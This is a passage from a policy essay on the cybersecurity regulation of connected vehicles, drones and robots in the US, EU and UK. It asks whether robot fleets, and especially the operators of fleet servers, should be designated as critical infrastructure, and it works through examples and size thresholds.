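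The limits on software start with cars of model year 2027, many of which went on sale during 2026. The limits on connection hardware start with model year 2030, or in January 2029 for parts that have no model year. Commerce gave hardware longer because carmakers need years to find, test and fit a different part. Carmakers and importers must also declare to the department that they comply.

From model year 2027, manufacturers under Chinese or Russian ownership or control are also generally barred from selling new connected cars in the United States, even cars they build there. Cars already on the road can stay there.

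The rule covers passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it doesn't apply to heavy lorries or most buses. Commerce said it would deal with those separately. The rule doesn't cover warehouse robots either, and a delivery robot that travels on pavements is unlikely to count as a road vehicle. If a Chinese supplier wrote the driving software for both a robotaxi and a small delivery robot, the rule could keep the robotaxi off the market but not the delivery robot.

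A robotaxi company has other duties, such as following California's emergency instructions, and NHTSA can order a recall if a software fault makes a car unsafe. None of these rules requires anyone to approve the security of the company's servers before its cars carry passengers.

### Foreign drones and flights beyond sight

On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added drones and critical drone parts made in any foreign country to its "Covered List" of equipment that it considers a national security risk. Congress had ordered a security review of the Chinese makers DJI and Autel, whose equipment would be listed automatically if no agency completed the review within a year. The FCC went much further by also listing drones from allied countries.

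A product on the list can't get a new FCC authorisation, which almost any device with a radio needs before a company can import or sell it. The action therefore blocked new foreign models, but it didn't stop people from flying drones they already owned or shops from selling models the FCC had approved earlier. In January 2026 the FCC exempted some products until 1 January 2027, including drones the Pentagon had cleared for military use and those with enough American content to count as domestic.

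The Pentagon's clearance includes some checks of a drone's security, but the exemption for American content doesn't. A company could qualify for that exemption by buying more of its parts in the United States, without improving its drones' passwords or updates.

The American Security Drone Act of 2023 stops federal agencies from buying drones made by companies linked to China and certain other countries. Since December 2025 it has also restricted the use of federal grants to buy or fly them. That affects local police and fire departments, which often pay for drones with federal money. The law has exceptions, including for some research and security work.

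Aviation law deals more directly with how companies run fleets. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires the pilot of a small commercial drone to keep it in sight, and companies that want to fly further have needed special permission. In August 2025 the agency proposed a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal would require operators to protect their networks and data against unauthorised access, and some of their staff would need security vetting.

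The proposal also based its requirements on fleet size. A package delivery company could fly up to 100 active drones under a fairly simple permit, but a larger fleet would need a certificate and closer supervision. A final rule could differ, and the threshold of 100 is arbitrary, but fleet size is a more direct measure of how many drones could crash than the operator's staff or revenue. A company with 20 employees and 500 drones would face the stricter rules, whereas a test of company size like the one in NIS2 might miss it.

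### Security duties for devices

Medical device law comes closest to requiring a secure robot. Since March 2023, a company seeking approval for a new internet-connected medical device has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The company must also show that its design process makes the device reasonably secure, provide patches, and list the device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this information.

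The list of components is particularly useful when researchers find a flaw in widely used software, because a hospital can check which of its devices contain that software without waiting for every maker to investigate. Such a list would have helped owners of the MiR, Enabled Robotics and UVD robots that shared the ROS flaw.

The FDA's security requirements apply to a robot only if its purpose makes it a medical device. A surgical robot is one, but a robot that carries linen and medicines around a hospital usually isn't, so a new delivery robot like Aethon's would probably not have to meet the requirements. Devices approved before March 2023 are also exempt unless the maker changes them enough to need a new application.

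The IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 is one of two broader laws that fill a little of the gap. It bars federal agencies from buying connected devices that would prevent them from meeting government security standards. Its definition covers devices that sense or act on the physical world, which fits robot dogs. The law doesn't apply to private buyers, but manufacturers may find it easier to sell everyone the version they built for the government.

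Since 2020, California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, each unit needs its own password or must make the owner set one before first use. This rules out the common mistake of leaving a shared default password in place, whatever the robot's job or origin. It might not have prevented the permission errors at DJI and SharkNinja.

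### Chinese humanoids and robot dogs

The United States has acted more slowly on Chinese walking robots than on Chinese cars and drones. Most official action in 2025 and 2026 consisted of requests, investigations and bills, which do not restrict buyers by themselves.

In May 2025, leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the FCC to look into Unitree because they were worried about its possible links to the Chinese military and the use of its robots in American institutions. A committee letter can pressure an agency, but it doesn't ban anything. The request did not depend on the UniPwn flaws, which researchers published four months later.

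In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, including through tariffs or quotas. The investigation mainly concerns whether the country relies too much on foreign suppliers. A tariff would make insecure robots more expensive without making them safer, and it could also raise the price of well-secured robot arms from Japan or Europe.

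The most direct proposal is the American Security Robotics Act, which senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced in March 2026. Elise Stefanik sponsored a version in the House. The bill would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from companies linked to China and other countries that the US government treats as adversaries. It resembles the earlier law on drones, but it imposes no requirements unless it is enacted.

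Even if Congress passed the bill, it would restrict federal agencies, not private buyers. A university could still buy a Unitree humanoid for its laboratory, as could a warehouse company that wanted a hundred. Unitree's low prices are a large part of its appeal to both, and the ban would not change those prices.

### Does a machine's origin show whether it is secure?

The cases so far suggest that a company's country of origin is a poor test of security. Researchers found serious flaws in systems from Unitree and DJI, which are Chinese, but also in systems from Tesla, Kia, Subaru and SharkNinja, which are neither Chinese nor Russian. The connected vehicle rule would not have prevented the Jeep attack, because it restricts suppliers and doesn't test a car's design.

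If an American police force replaced a Unitree robot dog with a Vision 60 from Philadelphia-based Ghost Robotics, the purchase would fit the aims of every measure against Chinese robots. But given the Vision 60 flaws described earlier, a stranger might still be able to control the new robot.

Supporters of the restrictions answer, with good reason, that they worry less about a careless maker than about one whose government could order it to misuse its access. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Even if a laboratory finds nothing wrong with today's software, the maker could send a harmful version next week. That version would carry a genuine signature, so robots whose security was working as designed would accept it.

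The Oslo bus test supports this argument, since fixing every software bug in the Yutong bus would not have removed the maker's access to it. A code review also can't show what a foreign government will demand in five years.

This is a convincing reason to limit who controls a fleet's servers and updates, but a much weaker reason to care where its motors were assembled. The connected vehicle rule fits this reasoning fairly well because it concentrates on connections and driving software and doesn't restrict most of the car's other parts. The FCC's action on drones fits it less well because it treated a drone from Germany or Japan much like one from China, although the argument about Chinese law doesn't apply to either country. A desire to protect American manufacturers may explain that choice better than security concerns do.

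An operator can also limit a maker's control without banning it, by inspecting updates before installing them, as Ruter planned to, or by running the fleet server itself. These measures cost less than replacing a fleet, and they also protect against an intruder at an American company. But inspections can miss things, so for a military base or a power station, a ban on makers that a hostile government could direct is probably safer. A supermarket with three floor-cleaning robots could reasonably settle for a separate network and control over its own updates.

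## Should robot fleets be designated as critical infrastructure?

Governments probably shouldn't designate all robot fleets as critical infrastructure, but there is a good case for designating a few. Designation is a legal decision or rule that places an organisation or function under duties such as managing risks and reporting incidents. The best candidates are fleets whose failure would stop or disrupt an essential service, and the duties should usually fall on whoever runs the fleet server.

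Few people seem to have argued the question directly. Companies and officials who mention robots and critical infrastructure together are usually warning that a robot could endanger a power station or a port, not suggesting that a fleet might deserve similar legal status. At a House hearing in March 2026, Matthew Malchano of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics asked for a CISA study of robots from adversary countries. Alias Robotics' *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate* calls for makers to design security in from the start and test it continuously. Unions attended a San Francisco hearing on robotaxis, but The Voice of San Francisco reported only their concern about jobs.

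The argument below is therefore a reconstruction from the evidence, not anyone's published position. It has four premises:

1. Some fleets perform functions that people cannot do without.
2. A single cause can make a whole fleet fail at once.
3. Makers and operators, left to themselves, spend too little on security.
4. Designation would impose duties that reduce the risk.

### Can people manage without the robots?

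People can now manage without most robots, but they can come to depend on them without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a hospital's robots make 600 deliveries a day, and its porters could take over 450 of them in an emergency. If the robots fail, 150 deliveries a day don't happen. If the hospital stops replacing porters who leave, until the rest could take over only 100 deliveries, the same failure leaves 500 a day undone.

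A fleet can also matter because of what it blocks. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

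The number of cars may be too high, since The Voice of San Francisco counted almost 1,600 *stoppages*, and one car can stop several times. San Francisco told the state regulator in a filing that its records didn't fully show the effect on emergency services, but that emergency dispatchers had faced long waits and slow responses.

This fleet wasn't essential in the usual sense, because passengers could have found another way home. But its cars obstructed the fire service, which is essential. The first premise should therefore include fleets that can obstruct an essential function as well as those that perform one.

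An important objection to designation is that critical infrastructure law protects functions, not technologies. It covers hospitals because patients need them, whatever machines the hospitals use. Fenkell (2026), who spoke for the AI data company Scale AI at the same House hearing, made a similar point about AI in general, saying that the government regulates the malicious use of a laptop, not the laptop itself. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that British ministers have defended their narrow list of essential services by saying "We regulate only where we must".

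Recent American experience supports the objection. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", meaning mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs, to its Covered List. The United States had otherwise mostly been slow to respond to walking robots. As with drones, the listing generally blocks new foreign models but not existing ones (FCC, 2026).

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says that the rule excludes arms bolted to a factory floor and probably covers mobile warehouse robots. It warns of difficult cases in between, such as a "fixed" robot that someone can reposition. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FCC listed power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, on the same day and had to revise its definition of them on 20 August. A law that designated "robots" would face the same problem of definition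 and would also cover many harmless machines.

The objection defeats a rule that names robots, but not a decision to designate a particular fleet because of what it does. Lists of functions also have a weakness, because a law that lists only services may miss a company whose machines can block a street.

### Do whole fleets really fail together?

This premise has the strongest evidence. Waymo's cars stalled because they all handled dark traffic lights in the same way, DJI's servers gave one man access to thousands of vacuums, and a faulty update reached a whole group of Jeeps.

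No attacker is publicly known to have halted an entire robot fleet in real use, so claims about the size of the risk should be modest. But that is a poor reason to delay designation, because critical infrastructure law also covers accidents, and the attack on Viasat's modems showed that an intruder can disable large numbers of machines at once.

Central control also makes recovery faster. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company began sending information about outages to its whole fleet after the power cut. Correcting a shared mistake in 1,000 privately owned cars of different makes would take far longer. Faster recovery reduces the damage from a fleet-wide failure, though it doesn't help an ambulance that is already stuck.

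### Would companies protect their fleets anyway?

Carnegie Mellon University's *Securing future robotics and autonomous systems* describes "systemic neglect" in robotics, where developers often prioritize a robot's capabilities over its security. The low rate of confirmed repairs in the December 2026 database fits this description, as does the fact that SharkNinja fixed its vacuums only after a researcher had published the flaw.

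Neglect can be rational for a company if other people bear most of the damage. Suppose a fleet-wide stop would cost the operator €2 million and everyone else €20 million, and that a €100,000 yearly security programme would cut the chance of a stop from 3% to 1%. The operator saves an average of

$$(0.03-0.01) \times €2\text{ million} = €40{,}000$$

a year, so it won't buy the programme. Counting everyone's losses, the saving is €440,000, and the programme is well worth its price. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, for instance, also hurt many suppliers and dealers.

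Some companies have strong reasons to spend on security. A robotaxi company can lose its permit, and Subaru fixed its server within a day without being designated critical infrastructure. The premise that companies spend too little on security is most convincing where a failure would mainly hurt strangers and buyers can't tell a secure robot from an insecure one. Making companies pay for the damage they cause would also help, but a small operator may not be able to pay.

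The duties would be expensive for small firms. Suppose staff and audits cost €80,000 a year. For the invented delivery firm with €8 million in turnover and 5,000 robots, that is 1% of turnover, or €16 per robot. If the firm's profit margin is 5%, it is also a fifth of its profit. For a company a hundred times larger with the same costs and margin, it would be only 0.2% of profit.

Lawmakers can reduce this burden by basing the duties on the possible harm. Exempting every small firm would be a mistake, because it would leave out large fleets like this one.

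### Would the duties help?

The premise that designation makes robots more secure is the weakest, because there is little direct evidence for it. The UN car rules, for example, did not prevent the Kia and Subaru flaws. But duties to control access, keep backups and plan for incidents address several failures that have happened.

The duties may also fall on the wrong company, since a hospital can't repair the maker's server. *The Robot Is Not the Problem* (Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, 2026), an essay on robots at sites such as pipelines and ports, points out that operators usually can't see where the maker processes their robots' data or which country's law applies. It advises operators to audit their existing contracts within 90 days, then insist on owning everything the robots record and deciding whether the maker may use it to train AI models.

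A port authority might win such terms and could demand faster security fixes in the same way, but a firm with 40 staff that buys from a large manufacturer probably couldn't. If the manufacturer runs the fleet server, a government should put at least some of the duties on the manufacturer.

Broad designation would also leave supervisors less time for each organisation. Ten inspectors who each complete eight audits a year can visit 160 organisations every two years, but if the government designates 1,600, they can visit each only once every 20 years. The European Commission plans to move some medium-to-large businesses into the less strictly supervised class, and cites supervisors' workload as one reason. It also wants the EU agency ENISA to recommend joint inspection teams for high-risk organisations that work across borders.

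In its analysis, ENISA could consider whether an organisation is a source of "supply chain concentration risk". One example would be the operator of a server that runs robots for hospitals in ten countries. A few thorough inspections of such servers would probably do more good than hundreds of forms filled in by their customers.

### Britain's critical suppliers

The United Kingdom is planning a power that could reach such a server. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers, as UK government's *Designating critical suppliers* explains. A supplier would have to meet four conditions:

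- It supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the same regulator already oversees, such as an operator of an essential service.
- It relies on network and information systems to do so.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the services of its customers.
- The disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in at least part of the country.

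The regulator must also consider whether customers could realistically get the same product or service elsewhere, and whether other rules already deal with the risk. It has to consult the supplier before designating it, and the supplier can appeal to a tribunal. Small digital and managed service providers can be critical suppliers, so a company couldn't avoid designation just by having few staff.

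The government's example is Synnovis, a laboratory company that tests samples for London hospitals. A cyberattack in June 2024 disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations and cost the company an estimated £32.7 million. The attack did not involve robots, but it shows how much hospitals can depend on one supplier's computers.

A company that ran delivery robots for 60 hospitals from one server might well meet all four conditions. A company serving only one hospital would struggle to meet the last condition, and the regulator might also decide that porters could do the robots' work. If the hospitals bought their robots from a dealer, the maker might not count as supplying the robots "directly", but it would still be supplying a service directly if it ran the server for them.

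The regulator's power to designate critical suppliers has a larger gap outside hospitals. A robotaxi company that serves the public isn't supplying a regulated organisation, so the regulator couldn't designate it for that service, even if its cars blocked fire stations across London.

The Bill is not yet law. MPs considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Further regulations will need to set out the detailed duties for critical suppliers. In *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK’s critical suppliers*, the law firm Slaughter and May expected companies to have until about 2028 to comply.

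### Five hard cases

Applying the four premises to particular fleets gives quite different answers.

Hospital delivery robots perform part of an essential function, and one server can stop all of them. But NIS2 already covers large hospitals, so designating each hospital's robots separately would mostly add paperwork. Designating the supplier makes more sense once many hospitals depend on it and can't replace its robots with staff.

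City robotaxis are the strongest candidates for designation today because they have already delayed emergency services. Philip Koopman, a robotaxi safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake (*Insurance Journal's Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises (2025)*). A city could make this proof a condition of the permit without designating the fleet. Designation would add duties to protect the fleet's server against intruders, which an earthquake driving test would not cover.

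A police force's two or three robot dogs don't need to be designated as critical infrastructure. Policing is essential, but officers can usually do the robots' work themselves, though sometimes at greater risk. Malchano of Boston Dynamics named five American public safety agencies that had recently adopted Chinese robot dogs, including the police in Topeka, Kansas. He has a commercial interest because his company sells a competing robot, but a flawed robot in a police operation is still a problem. Purchasing rules that require a login and prompt security fixes would address that problem more directly than designation.

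Farm machines are harder to judge because their importance depends on the date. Suppose a region's 1,000 harvesters need 15 days to bring in the crop, and the weather gives them 20. If 600 of them share a server and stop for $t$ days, the region still gets its whole harvest as long as

$$20{,}000 - 600t \ge 15{,}000$$

or just over eight days. If rain shortens the season to 16 days, the limit falls to about 40 hours, and a ten-day stop would cost a third of the crop. In January the same stop would cost almost nothing. This also assumes that farmers can share the remaining machines perfectly, which they can't.

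The maker's server is therefore a plausible candidate for designation if one company dominates a region. Most farms are too small to fall under NIS2, and the British Bill leaves out the food sector. A ministerial letter of July 2026, listed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), explains this choice to MPs. A rule for harvesters would work best if it required makers to delay risky updates until after the harvest and to let machines run without the server.

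A large number of household robots isn't enough to make them critical infrastructure. Hundreds of thousands of robot vacuums could expose people's homes to a stranger, but nobody's life depends on them, so product law suits them much better. This would change if many disabled people came to rely on household robots to eat or get out of bed, because even a short failure could then be dangerous.

### Who should have the duties?

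No single approach covers all these cases.

| Approach | Where it works best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Designate the function | Hospitals and other services that people already depend on | Flaws that only the maker can repair, and fleets that merely block a service |
| Designate the fleet server's operator | Many robots or customers that depend on one server | Flaws in robots that an attacker can reach without the server |
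| Designate the maker | Shared keys, updates and design | Careless use by customers |
| Product law | Household robots and small buyers | How an operator runs its fleet |
| Restrict foreign models | New robots that a hostile government might control | Flaws in domestic robots and in those already in use |

Designating the server's operator seems the best addition to existing law, because it puts the duties on the organisation that can stop or misdirect the whole fleet, which is often the maker. If a hospital or city runs its own server, it takes on those duties, and the maker still has to comply with product law.

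Governments have shown more interest in restricting suppliers. The FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) lists many supporters of the agency's robot rule, including Boston Dynamics and several think tanks. The agency chose only favourable reactions, so the list doesn't show how buyers or foreign makers saw the rule. The House of Representatives has also passed a measure to stop the Pentagon from buying certain humanoid robots (Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026)).

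Britain is moving the same way. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports that late amendments would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. In June, EU ministers still disagreed about a similar power, which the Netherlands wanted limited to the most significant risks (Agence Europe, *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*). These measures may exclude dangerous suppliers, but they don't make the remaining suppliers more careful.

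### What would a robot megawatt be?

A threshold based on combined capacity could identify important fleets better than the staff and finance limits in NIS2. Electricity law offers two models.

The European Commission's January 2026 proposal would cover an electricity producer only if its sites can together generate more than 1 megawatt. A producer with five 300-kilowatt solar farms would exceed that threshold, with a total of 1.5 megawatts, although no single farm would. The Commission's reason is that interference with a producer's computers could cause its capacity to be lost, become uncontrollable or come under someone else's control, all of which can also happen to a robot fleet.

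But the 1-megawatt rule narrows NIS2 instead of extending it, because a producer must still pass the ordinary size test. If the EU copied the rule for robots, the delivery firm with 40 staff would stay outside NIS2 however many robots it had. In *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), the industry group DigitalEurope argues for narrowing the law further, to cover only a company's core business. This would spare a shop with a few delivery robots, but it could also exempt a large retailer that ran thousands of them as a sideline.

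The British Bill contains a better model. It would regulate companies that remotely control household equipment, such as car chargers and batteries, with a combined capacity of at least 300 megawatts, whether or not they own it. If each home charger is rated at 7 kilowatts, a company would reach the threshold with about 43,000 of them. According to the UK government's *Large load controllers*, it would then be regulated automatically and have three months to notify the regulator. Intermediaries authorised to change the control signals would also be covered.

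The UK government's draft *Scoping guidance for the load control subsector* would also set two tiers of companies and apply the duties in proportion to the load, the complexity of the system and the possible harm. This proportionate approach would suit small robot operators too.

Robots have no equally convenient unit. One option is to add up the energy of all the moving machines:

$$E_{\text{fleet}} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} m_i v_i^2$$

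where $m_i$ is the mass of each machine and $v_i$ its normal speed. The table uses assumed but realistic masses and speeds.

| Fleet | Machines | Mass of each | Speed | Combined energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 1,500 | 2,000 kg | 13 m/s | 253,500 kJ |
| Pavement delivery robots | 5,000 | 40 kg | 1.5 m/s | 225 kJ |
| Robot vacuums | 674,000 | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 121 kJ |
| Hospital delivery robots | 20 | 300 kg | 1 m/s | 3 kJ |

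All 674,000 vacuums together have less kinetic energy than one moving robotaxi, which has 169 kJ. Ranking by kinetic energy is a sensible way to compare how much damage the machines could do if someone misdirected them. It reflects the consequences of a shutdown poorly, because the hospital's robots rank last and a stationary robotaxi has no kinetic energy.

Location also matters for robots, because 1,000 stopping in one city centre cause far more trouble than ten stopping in each of 100 towns. By contrast, losing a megawatt anywhere on a grid has roughly the same effect on its balance of supply and demand. A robot threshold would therefore have to measure at least three things: how much harm the machines could do if misdirected, how many could block the same area, and how much of their essential work people couldn't take over.

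The simplest workable designation rule might count the machines that one server can command within one city, with separate limits for cars, drones and pavement robots. A company might split its fleet between two servers to stay below the limit. That would be an improvement if the servers and their software were fully separate, because one failure could no longer stop every robot. The regulator should count all the machines together if the servers share software or staff logins.

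An amendment that MPs discussed in February 2026 would cap how many customers in a sector one managed service provider could serve, to prevent dependence on it (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026)). A similar cap on robot suppliers could force hospitals to turn down the most secure one because it already had too many customers, so stricter duties for large suppliers seem preferable.

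Any fixed size threshold will miss some important fleets. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Baroness Kidron to fix the same problem with data centres. A data centre below the normal capacity threshold would still count if the regulator thought an incident there would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. A similar clause for robots would let a regulator add the supplier of a few hundred hospital robots if the hospitals no longer had enough porters to do the robots' work.
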